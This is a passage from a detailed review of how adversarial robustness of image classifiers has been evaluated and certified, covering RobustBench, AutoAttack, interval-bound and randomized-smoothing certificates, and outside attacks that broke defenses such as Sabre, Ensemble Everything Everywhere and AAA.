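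The study doesn't cover every defense of the period, since several authors did not reply or could not supply a model. Some original scores came from only part of the test set, so a difference of a point or two may partly be sampling error. Neither limitation matters much for drops of 20 to 40 points.

### One network from 2017 to 2026

The CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues has an unusually long public record. In July 2017, they invited outsiders to attack it, as they had done with their digit classifier. They kept the weights secret but published a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that anyone could later check that they had released the same network. The best black-box attack on their list, one of their own, reduced the network's accuracy to 63.39%. In December they released the weights, and a 20-step PGD attack immediately reduced accuracy to 47.04%.

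The first white-box entry in the challenge reduced the network's accuracy to 47.04%. In August 2018, Tianhang Zheng submitted a new method, the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, which reduced it to 44.71%. Three days later Zheng submitted ordinary 20-step PGD with ten random restarts, which reached 45.21%, so running the old attack ten times was enough to get most of the improvement. In 2020, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered the figure to 44.04%. They almost certainly attacked the same weights, because they describe their copy of the network as publicly available, with the same reported score of 47.04%.

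In April 2026, RobustBench still listed 44.04% as the best known score. By that figure, more than eight years of attacks had lowered the first white-box score by three points, while a single test had lowered one of the scores above it by 40 points.

Part of the reason is that nothing in the network interferes with its gradients, so even 20 steps of PGD find most of the adversarial examples. The three white-box attacks in AutoAttack work differently but gave nearly the same result, leaving accuracy between 44.28% and 44.75%. All four attacks together left it at 44.04%, only 0.24 points below the best single attack, so they must be failing on nearly the same images. On the first version of bilateral adversarial training, by contrast, accuracy under the white-box attacks ranged from 29% to 70%.

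*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), which introduced MultiTargeted, had found a similar pattern. When it targeted only the two most likely wrong classes, the attack clearly beat ordinary PGD on every network tested except that of Mądry and colleagues, where a better loss could improve the attack only slightly.

The true robust accuracy could still be well below 44%. The three attacks that agree all use gradients, so they could be missing the same adversarial examples. Square Attack does not use gradients, but it only reduced accuracy to 53.10%, so it is too weak here to rule this out.

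The network has also become a standard target for attack developers. By 2021, gaps of only 0.03 and 0.04 points separated the top three attacks on the challenge's leaderboard, and RobustBench warned that some attacks might be overfitted to this network. Such overfitting makes it harder to compare attacks but helps in evaluating the network, because an attack that works only on this network still gives a valid upper bound on its robustness.

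### RobustBench

A single large test goes out of date as soon as new defenses appear, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) set up a permanent leaderboard. An earlier website, RobustML, had collected claims of robustness and outside attacks on them, but it ran no attacks of its own, and outsiders submitted them too rarely to keep it useful. RobustBench independently runs AutoAttack on every model that researchers share, and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

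The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defense:

- **Models whose gradients are generally zero,** for example because they round their inputs. Somebody would have to adapt BPDA to each one.
- **Models that make random choices.** Their answers vary from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and averaging gradients is not always enough.
- **Models that run a search each time they classify an image,** as Defense-GAN does.

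These are roughly the features that produced the three types of obfuscated gradients in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses with these features often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred to exclude some defenses rather than publish unreliable scores. They promised to relax the rules once somebody finds a standard test that works for the excluded defenses.

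They also made AutoAttack print a warning that the result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. A black-box attack that beats the white-box ones was one of the warning signs from 2018. They based the rule on the k-Winners-Take-All network, where Square Attack lowered the score by more than ten points. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard lists such results in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, next to the AutoAttack score, and ranks models by that column.

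In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for changes of up to 8/255 had 99 entries, including one undefended network for comparison. The top entry, a large adversarially trained network that also learned from 300 million synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It labeled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the undefended network. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th. The newest entries dated from 2024.

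For 83 of the 99 entries, the best known score is the same as the AutoAttack score. For another 11, the models' own authors had added MultiTargeted to their tests, which lowered the score by 0.13 points at most. The other five are k-Winners-Take-All, a mixture of two networks called MixedNUTS (which lost 0.37 points), and three models that add a component to an existing network. For those three, the list also gives the score of the network without the addition:

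| Added component | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the network now ranked first | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the network now ranked fourth | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A neural-ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small deviations from the average in a network's inner values. A neural-ODE block replaces ordinary layers with a differential equation that the computer solves for each image. Each addition seems to improve robustness by one to five points under AutoAttack, but when an attack takes the addition into account, the network does worse than it did without the addition.

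The better attacks were simple. The one on MeanSparse combined Auto-PGD with BPDA. The one on the neural-ODE model used Auto-PGD to make adversarial examples on the network without its ODE block, then tried them on the full model. That model now ranks 16th, but would have ranked fifth under AutoAttack. The leaderboard's automatic warning flags the neural-ODE result as potentially unreliable but misses the two MeanSparse results.

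A score may be unchanged only because nobody has attacked the model with a method designed for it, and the list does not show how many models have been attacked this way. The 83 unchanged scores therefore do not establish that AutoAttack is right about 84% of the time. Most of these models are ordinary networks with some form of adversarial training, for which AutoAttack's estimate is probably close to their true robustness.

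### Standard and adaptive tests

AutoAttack and the study by Tramèr and colleagues appeared in the same year and covered some of the same defenses, so the two approaches can be roughly compared. Against Ensemble Diversity, the tailored attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0% and 1% on two versions at a larger limit. Against Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, the tailored attack left under 0.5% and AutoAttack left 0%. Against ME-Net with adversarial training, the tailored attack left 32% and AutoAttack left 26.3%. Only k-Winners-Take-All did much better against AutoAttack, with 18.50% accuracy compared with 0.16% under the tailored attack, though on a different network. The two groups did not always use the same models or limits, but AutoAttack, without any tuning, could evidently do much of what Tramèr and colleagues had thought required an expert.

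AutoAttack searches only for an image that the classifier mislabels, so it does not test whether the image could also evade a detector. Even on ordinary networks, other attacks sometimes do slightly better. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the *MNIST Challenge* digit classifier to 88.50%, but a method submitted in 2019 had already reduced it to 88.06%.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure involving a type of defense, introduced in 2024, that gives every class a "dummy" partner. A CIFAR-10 network of this kind has 20 outputs instead of ten. During training, it learns to label an ordinary picture of a truck "truck" and an adversarial one "dummy truck". In use, the program converts "dummy truck" back to "truck", so both answers are correct. This design was meant to avoid the accuracy lost by forcing a network to treat ordinary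 and adversarial images alike.

Suppose a picture of a truck has logits of 4 for "truck", 3 for "dummy truck" and 2 for "dog". AutoAttack tries to push some other output above "truck", and the easiest one to raise is the dummy, because the network has learned to respond to attacks in just this way. The attack might end with 1 for "truck", 6 for "dummy truck" and 2 for "dog". It has achieved its objective, but the final answer is still "truck". To change the answer, an attack has to satisfy

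$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of real classes and $y+K$ is the dummy partner of $y$. Yu and colleagues therefore lower both logits at once. They weight the term for the real class by $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})})$ and the term for the dummy by $1-\alpha$, so the attack concentrates on whichever is currently higher. The constant $c$ sets how sharply it switches. A gradual switch worked better than attacking only the higher of the two.

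The best dummy-class model tested scored 58.61% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack. Two others fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%, and three models for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, lost between 10 and 15 points. Against the best model, the new attack took three steps to overtake the result AutoAttack reached after 4,900.

The dummy classes may even have made the best model less robust. RobustBench lists two similarly small networks that used fast versions of adversarial training, and they score 43% and 44%. The training differs in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

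As Yu and colleagues describe it, this defense breaks none of RobustBench's three rules. It has useful gradients, makes no random choices and runs no search. The rules exclude defenses that make an attack's search difficult, but against this defense the search works well and has the wrong goal. Yu and colleagues write that such defenses "strategically exploited" the assumptions behind standard tests, but they offer no evidence that anyone did so on purpose. As with the thirteen defenses of 2020, selection alone could produce this result, because ideas that happen to defeat the standard attack get the highest scores.

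Another criticism is that AutoAttack might be too weak. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) looked for a stronger set of attacks. They took gradient-based attacks that search for the smallest successful change, and measured on 17 models how much each attack contributed relative to the computation it used. They then used a program to assemble sets of attacks within fixed budgets, and tested these sets on 13 other models.

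Under the usual limits on each pixel value, the largest set of attacks did worse than AutoAttack by 0.2 points on average, and it never lowered AutoAttack's score by more than 0.5 points on any of the 30 models. With limits on Euclidean distance, it beat AutoAttack by 1.5 points on average and matched or beat it on all 13 models. Six years of further work on gradient attacks had therefore added very little to the kind of test used for RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking. This is reassuring for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it is weak evidence about unusual defenses. The pool contained no black-box attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool does not give faithful results for defenses that obscure their gradients.

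They object more to the single limit. A leaderboard might compare models only at 8/255, but a model that leads there may trail at a larger limit. When they varied the Euclidean limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking, and when they varied the per-pixel limit on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two. They propose ranking models by their accuracy over the whole range of limits.

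Their method also saves computation. A tester can reject a new defense without running the full budget of attacks if it does worse after a small budget than an established defense does after the full one. This shows only that the new defense is weaker against that set of attacks.

AutoAttack takes little effort to run and catches most weak defenses, including many that had passed peer review, so there is little excuse for publishing a defense without it. A high AutoAttack score is usually reliable for a plain network with adversarial training, where different attacks agree closely and later ones have rarely changed the result by more than a fraction of a point. For a network with an added component or an unusual set of outputs, the score may be off by two to almost thirty points, so somebody has to design an attack for that specific defense. Croce and colleagues themselves ask for such attacks,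 especially on the entries they flag.

Even then, the result is only an upper bound on the model's true robustness. RobustBench lists one model, a five-layer network in 92nd place, whose true robustness cannot be far below its score, because its designers had proved almost all of its measured robustness.

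## A network whose robustness was proved

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained the five-layer network in 92nd place so that they could prove part of its robustness. For 32.24% of CIFAR-10's test images, they proved that the network gives the right label under every change of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, according to RobustBench. The network's true robust accuracy on this test set lies between these two figures, which differ by 0.4 percentage points, or 40 of the 10,000 images.

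Certificates make this possible because they supply a lower bound. Let $V(c)$ be the share of test images that the classifier $c$ labels correctly and that have a certificate. Then for any valid attack $A$,

$$V(c) \le R(c) \le S_A(c).$$

A new attack can lower the right-hand side, and a better proof method can raise the left-hand side. But no attack can push the score below $V(c)$ if the proof is correct and the program that carries it out has no errors.

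| Test set and limit | Proved | Left by AutoAttack | Earlier score under attack | Images still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.24% | 32.64% | 34.29% | 40 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.32% | 93.96% | 96.38% | 64 |

The MNIST figures are for another network by Zhang and colleagues, which Croce and Hein found to be the most robust of the nine MNIST networks they tested at this limit. The black-box Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, while the best white-box attack reduced it only to 94.88%. With most networks, this warning sign would leave us unsure how much further a better attack could lower the accuracy, but the proof for this network limits any further drop to 0.64 points.

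A certificate can also show which of two models is more robust. The CIFAR-10 network is provably more robust than all seven entries below it on the leaderboard, since the best of them scores at most 29.35%. How it compares with the models above it is less certain. The network in 91st place has a best known score of 34.22%, but RobustBench lists no proved figure for it, so it could be the less robust of the two.

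### Interval bounds

Finding the exact worst case for a network is NP-hard, which in practice means that the computing time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Most certificates therefore come from conservative methods, which either prove that an image is robust or give no answer. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest of these. It computes a range for every value in the network, layer by layer, wide enough to include everything the attacker could cause. If a layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, and its inputs lie between $\underline{h}$ and $\overline{h}$, its outputs lie between

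$$W\,\frac{\overline{h}+\underline{h}}{2} + b \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{\overline{h}-\underline{h}}{2}.$$

The first part is the midpoint of the range and the second is half its width.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. A layer with two neurons computes $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2 - 0.1$. The midpoints are 1.0 and 0.1, and both half-widths are 0.2, with 0.1 from each pixel, so $z_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $z_2$ between −0.1 and 0.3. After ReLU, the layer's outputs are $h_1$, between 0.8 and 1.2, and $h_2$, between 0 and 0.3.

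Let $m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.6$ be the right label's lead over the only other label. For the unaltered image, $m$ is 0.3. IBP combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$ and gets a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1. This bound is negative, so IBP can't certify the image, even though the lead never falls below 0.1. The bound is too low because IBP treats the two neurons as if they were independent. An attacker has to lower $x_1$ to 0.5 to minimize $h_1$ and raise it to 0.7 to maximize $h_2$, so no single image can do both.

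Linear bounds keep the connection by expressing each neuron in terms of the pixels. Here $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2$, because $z_1$ is always positive. For a neuron whose range runs from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, ReLU never exceeds the straight line between its values at the two ends:

$$\max(z, 0) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

With $l = -0.1$ and $u = 0.3$, this gives $h_2 \le 0.75\,(z_2 + 0.1) = 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2)$. The lead is therefore at least

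$$x_1 + x_2 - 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2) - 0.6 = 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.6,$$

which is smallest at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, where it equals 0.05. The image is certified.

CROWN, an earlier method that uses linear bounds, works back in this way from the last layer to the pixels. To draw the straight lines, it first needs a range for every neuron, and computing those ranges with linear bounds as well is very slow. CROWN-IBP, by Zhang and colleagues, instead gets the ranges from IBP, which takes about as long as running the network twice, and uses linear bounds only for the final backward pass. The range from −0.1 to 0.3 in the example also came from IBP.

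### Training for provability

Adversarial training uses an attack to estimate the worst-case loss, and the estimate may be too low. Zhang and colleagues instead compute the loss from the smallest leads they can prove, which gives an estimate that may be too high but never too low. They use a weighted average of the IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds, which is also a valid bound. When training for 8/255, they start with all the weight on CROWN-IBP, because IBP's ranges are so wide early on that they make training unstable, and then gradually shift the weight to IBP.

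Training ends with the looser bound because networks trained with IBP usually do better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on linear bounds alone restricts the weights too much, especially at large limits. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite another explanation, that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and so harder to optimize.

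A network trained with IBP also becomes suited to proofs that use IBP. For one such network at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues could prove robustness on 26.66% of images with IBP but only 17.32% with CROWN, which normally gives much tighter bounds. A proved score therefore depends on the method of proof, much as an attacked score depends on the attack. Unlike a weak attack, though, a poor method of proof makes a network look less robust than it is.

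### Randomized smoothing

IBP and CROWN have to follow every layer, and their bounds get looser as networks grow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, treat the network as a black box. They add random noise to the image many times, classify each noisy copy, and answer with the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. If the network gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, they prove that no change with a Euclidean length below

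$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "truck" and the rest "dog", with $\sigma = 0.5$. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The worst possible network has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, because the shift then moves as many copies as possible across it. Even for that network, the share labelled "truck" after the shift is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $\|\delta\|$ reaches 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With 99% of copies labelled "truck", the certified radius would be 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

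The formula needs the true probabilities, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a value that $p_A$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 could produce up to ten wrong certificates on average. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of no more than about $3.8\,\sigma$.

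The guarantee applies to an ideal classifier that uses the true probabilities. The program people would run estimates them from a sample, and it declines to answer if the two leading labels are too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the program decline much more often while staying within the certified radius. They suggest a variant of the theorem that would certify a margin between the two labels.

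Smoothing works with networks of any size or design, and in 2019 it was the only certified defense shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet pictures. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds.

| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### What the guarantees cost

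The CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The top network on the leaderboard gets about twice as many right, and even under the best known attack it is more accurate than this one is on unaltered images. Someone who needs a working classifier would almost certainly choose the leaderboard network, even though its robustness hasn't been proved. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on unaltered images to 54.53% by giving them more weight in training, but the proved share fell to 30.45%. Reducing the limit to 2/255 helps much more. Their best network at that limit labels 71.52% of unaltered images correctly and has certificates for 53.97%.

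A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was proved for. An ImageNet picture of the usual size consists of about 150,000 numbers, so a change of Euclidean length 0.5, spread evenly over them, shifts each by a third of one colour level on the scale of 0 to 255. Although 0.5 looks large next to 8/255, an attacker who may change every number by 8 levels can easily exceed a certified Euclidean radius of 0.5.

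For the same reason, a high certified accuracy means little unless the limit on the changes is also given. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 77.0% on CIFAR-10, computed on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its limit is 3.0 on the sum of all the changes, while changing every number by 8/255 adds up to 96, so the 77.0% is not comparable with the 32.24%. The study is evidence that certification now takes less computing power.

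Much of the 2026 work on certified training for ordinary ReLU networks concerns small limits. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on two sets of small ImageNet-style pictures. It leaves 8/255 out of its comparison because another approach is the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. That approach uses a Lipschitz bound, which is a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. For example, if the right label leads by 0.5 and the lead can change by at most 10 per unit of change in the image, no change smaller than 0.05 can alter the network's answer.

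Other recent methods mix adversarial training with IBP. Melis and colleagues train a teacher network adversarially, then train a second network to match, on adversarial examples, the teacher's answers on the unaltered images. They add an IBP term to keep the second network's robustness provable. They report the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on several benchmarks, up to 5.40 points higher than a related method that copies the teacher's internal values. The training loss in such methods is no longer a valid bound on the worst-case loss, but the certified results still hold because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

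The checking can take a lot of computing power. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster in which each machine had four H100 graphics processors and two terabytes of memory.

### Proofs about a slightly different network

A proof usually treats a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round after each operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to contradict a verifier called MIPVerify. It is a complete verifier, meaning that it should either prove an image robust or produce a counterexample. Their attack has three steps:

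1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier itself to find the permitted change that brings the right label's lead closest to zero.
3. Add random changes of about two ten-millionths to that image and keep those that help, until rounding errors tip the network into a wrong label.

They tried this on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the same network on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. A fast but less precise way of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82, and the most resistant method accounted for eight. So a certificate that holds for a network on one computer can fail on another, even with the same weights.

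Jia and Rinard prepared their images to lie at the edge of what the verifier would accept. Few ordinary test images are likely to lie there, so published certified accuracies are probably close to correct. Looser methods also have some protection, because their bounds leave a margin that rounding errors would have to exceed. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

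That margin disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that, in exact arithmetic, comes right up to the point of switching on but never does. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors switched the neuron on. This matters to anyone who would trust a stranger's network because a verifier approved it.

Jia and Rinard stress that verifying a slightly larger limit than needed guarantees nothing, since an attacker who controls the network can enlarge the effect of rounding errors. Exact arithmetic would probably be too slow. A verifier can round every bound in the safe direction, but the result then holds only for the way of computing the network that the verifier assumed. Networks restricted to coarse, evenly spaced values avoid the problem, though in 2020 few people had studied how to make them robust. The problem is still open for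 newer certificates, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines it for Lipschitz bounds.

### An audit with mislabelled training images

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted weak points in a defended network and then looked for them. They took 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, chosen because a small change would probably alter their labels, and gave each the label of the most likely wrong class. They call these images canaries. After training a defended network on the altered dataset, they picked out the canaries it had learned to mislabel and searched for small changes that would restore the original labels.

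On an adversarially trained network, the search within 8/255 succeeded for 91.10% of the learned canaries, while an ordinary attack on test images succeeded 36.82% of the time. For certified defenses, the audit also tests the proof. A certificate covers whatever label the network gives, even a wrong one, so a single canary whose predicted label changed inside its certified radius would refute the guarantee.

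Jung and Szyller found no such case for either randomized smoothing or CROWN-IBP. But the canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, averaging 0.061 compared with 0.449 for smoothing (Euclidean distance) and 0.0090 compared with 0.0459 for CROWN-IBP (change per pixel value). About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a radius of zero, so they had no guarantee. This doesn't contradict the certificates, which guarantee nothing about images they don't cover. But a particular image's radius can be far from the average, though images with deliberately false labels are an extreme case.

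Finding no violations is only modest evidence that the certificates are correct. With 1% canaries, the CROWN-IBP network had learned about a third of them, or roughly 160 images. The search used a 20-step PGD attack, which could have missed a counterexample. It also did not exploit rounding, so it probably would not have found errors like those in MIPVerify.

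## Three image defenses revised after outside tests, 2022 to 2026

A certificate limits how far any later attack can lower a score. Sabre, Ensemble Everything Everywhere and AAA had no certificates for their claimed robustness, and outsiders got much lower scores for all three. The dispute continued as people changed the defense, corrected the attack or proposed a replacement.

### Sabre

The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre, which filters the frequencies in an image and rebuilds the image before classifying it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found clear signs of gradient masking in Sabre's published evaluation and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line of that code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. The same conference had accepted AI-Guardian,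 another image defense that Carlini broke, in 2023.

Such a bug is easy to miss. If an error affects only the gradients, the model still labels every image as before. The only symptom is that attacks fail, which is what the defense's developers hope to see.

The Sabre team responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. The new code contained a second bug, and changing one more line reduced accuracy to below the baseline. Carlini posted these results on 6 May 2024, and the team changed the defense again. This time Carlini switched off one line while computing the attack, and accuracy returned to 0%.

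Sabre's code was public, so Carlini could find the line responsible, and anyone who doubted the result could change that line and rerun the test.

Revising a defense also makes progress hard to measure, because a best known score applies to one fixed model and a changed defense has no record of failed attacks behind it. The conference's reviewers had not seen the added component either, so their acceptance of the paper was no evidence that the component worked. Each release of Sabre needed its own adaptive attack, and each time someone outside the Sabre team supplied one that worked.

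### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started by attaching a simple classifier to each layer of a 152-layer network and attacking the network's final answer. When the attack made the network label a dog "car", the classifiers on most of the inner layers still labeled it a dog. Attacks on early layers also mostly did not affect the late ones. An attacker would presumably find it harder to fool many layers at once.

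Their defense therefore classifies each image by a vote among the network's layers. It also gives the network four copies of the image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and randomly shifts each copy, changes its contrast and colour, and adds noise. They took this idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

The voting rule, CrossMax, is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the result. Suppose three layers give these logits to a picture of a dog, and an attack has fooled the third:

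| | "Dog" | "Car" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 3 | 8 |

An average would give "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, which leaves 0, 0 and −20 for "dog" and −3, −2 and 0 for "car". It then subtracts from each class the highest value that any layer gives it, which changes nothing here because both maxima are already 0. Finally, it takes the median for each class. "Dog" gets 0 and "car" gets −2, so "dog" wins. (When the voters are layers of one network, the defense uses the third-highest value instead of the median.)

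A rule like this also makes gradients less useful. The median depends on whichever layer is in the middle, so its gradient carries little information about the other layers, and a small change to the image can put a different layer in the middle. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered this an advantage and described it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. After testing variants of the rule, they concluded that it was very likely not accidentally masking gradients.

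Their best model without adversarial training combined three such networks. Under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models, it scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The leading models on RobustBench scored 73.71% and 42.67%. With light adversarial training, the scores rose to 78.13% and 51.28%, which would have been records on both datasets.

These comparisons were weaker than they looked. The CIFAR-10 scores came from 128 images, so their standard error is almost four points, and the apparent record of 78.13% led by only 4.4 points. For the CIFAR-100 model that scored 48.16%, the same table lists 40.63% and 37.32% for the two stages of the attack, both below the leaderboard's 42.67%. Randomness probably explains the difference, since an image that fools the model during the attack may get the right label when the model classifies it again.

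Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued for their defense by pointing to how attacks changed the images. Attacks on ordinary networks make changes that look like noise, but attacks on theirs made changes that people could recognize as features of the wrong class. They proposed that a model with this property will usually be robust.

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the randomness and the voting rule both masked gradients. They reduced accuracy to nearly zero using standard techniques for adaptive attacks, but this time the attack was faulty.

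The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round correctly kept every pixel value within 8/255 of the image it started from, but the next round started from the altered image instead of the original, so the changes added up. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a measured change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255, enough to hide the original image under noise.

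Fort had tried to reproduce the attack with a program that tracked the size of the changes, got different results, and then found the error in the attackers' private code. Zhang confirmed the error in an email on 10 December 2024. Two days later Tramèr wrote publicly, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." The matter was easy to settle because the threat model set a precise limit on the changes. A script that compared each final image with the original, like the one the organisers of the *MNIST Challenge* ran on every submission, would have caught the error before publication.

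Once they had corrected the attack, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues still broke most of the defense:

| Dataset | Standard attack | Corrected adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

According to Fort, who co-authored the defense, the outside attack targeted a simple public demonstration of it. Fort's own attack on a stronger version, within the limit, left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Fort calls this figure preliminary but considers it meaningful robustness. An ordinary network would score close to 0%, so the defense may well provide some robustness. Still, Fort's figure is far below the 46.29% that the original paper reported for a single network of the stronger kind. On CIFAR-10, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44% accuracy.

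Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two images that had fooled the model within the 8/255 limit. One had been changed from a house to a road, and the other from the sea to a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong label as the model. If a permitted change turns a house into a road, the label "road" is hardly wrong. This is a fair objection to the limit, especially for images only 32 pixels wide, but two examples don't show how often the problem occurs. The top models on RobustBench are tested under the same limit, so the objection doesn't explain why this one scores so much lower. The images also show that an attack can look meaningful to people and still succeed, so recognizable attacks are poor evidence of robustness.

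### AAA and the attacker who changes direction

AAA, short for "adversarial attack on attackers", is a 2022 defense with a narrower scope. It is meant to protect a model that people can use only through a service that returns a score for each class. An attacker can use those scores to search for adversarial images without gradients. Square Attack, for example, keeps a random change to an image only if it shrinks the correct label's lead over the next-highest label.

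AAA leaves the model and its labels alone and falsifies the lead. If the true lead is $L$, the original version shows

$$D(L) = 2\left\lfloor \frac{L}{\tau}\right\rfloor \tau + \tau - L,$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, 6 by default, and the brackets mean rounding down. A true lead of 11 appears as 7, and a true lead of 10 appears as 8. The attacker has made progress but sees the lead grow, and so discards the change.

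AAA doesn't change the labels, so the same adversarial examples still work. It doesn't affect attackers who have the weights or who use only the labels. AAA can therefore support only the claim that attackers who rely on scores won't succeed within a certain number of queries. That claim is legitimate because a service can charge for queries or limit them, but it has to hold for attackers who know about AAA.

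A reviewer of the original paper noticed that an attacker could look for changes that *increase* the lead. AAA's designers then replaced the straight lines with a wave, so that the displayed lead moves in the right direction in some places and the wrong direction in others. They claimed this version would resist adaptive attacks.

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested an attack that alternately lowers and raises the displayed lead, switching whenever progress stalls. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had labelled correctly, and allowed changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value and 2,500 queries per picture. On RegNet-Y, the new attack lowered the accuracy of the wave version from 61.7% to 41.5%. On two other networks, accuracy fell by 14 to 16 points.

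Dashtbani, Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, also devised Pendulum, an attack on AAA that reverses direction. Neither attack requires knowing AAA's constants.

### The replacements

Fu and colleagues proposed a replacement, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), which makes the displayed lead jump between two lines. With their settings, $b$ is the largest multiple of 6 that does not exceed the true lead $L$, and $u = L - b$. DLD shows either $b + 1.8 + 0.7u$ or $b + 1.8 - 0.3u$, switching every time $L$ changes by 0.12. True leads of 11, 10.9 and 10.7 appear as 6.3, 11.2 and 6.4, so small steps in either direction give confusing results.

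They tested it with four attacks, all based on Square Attack. The table gives the accuracy left on RegNet-Y:

| How the attacker treats each change | No defense | AAA, original | AAA, wave | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it if the displayed lead shrinks | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
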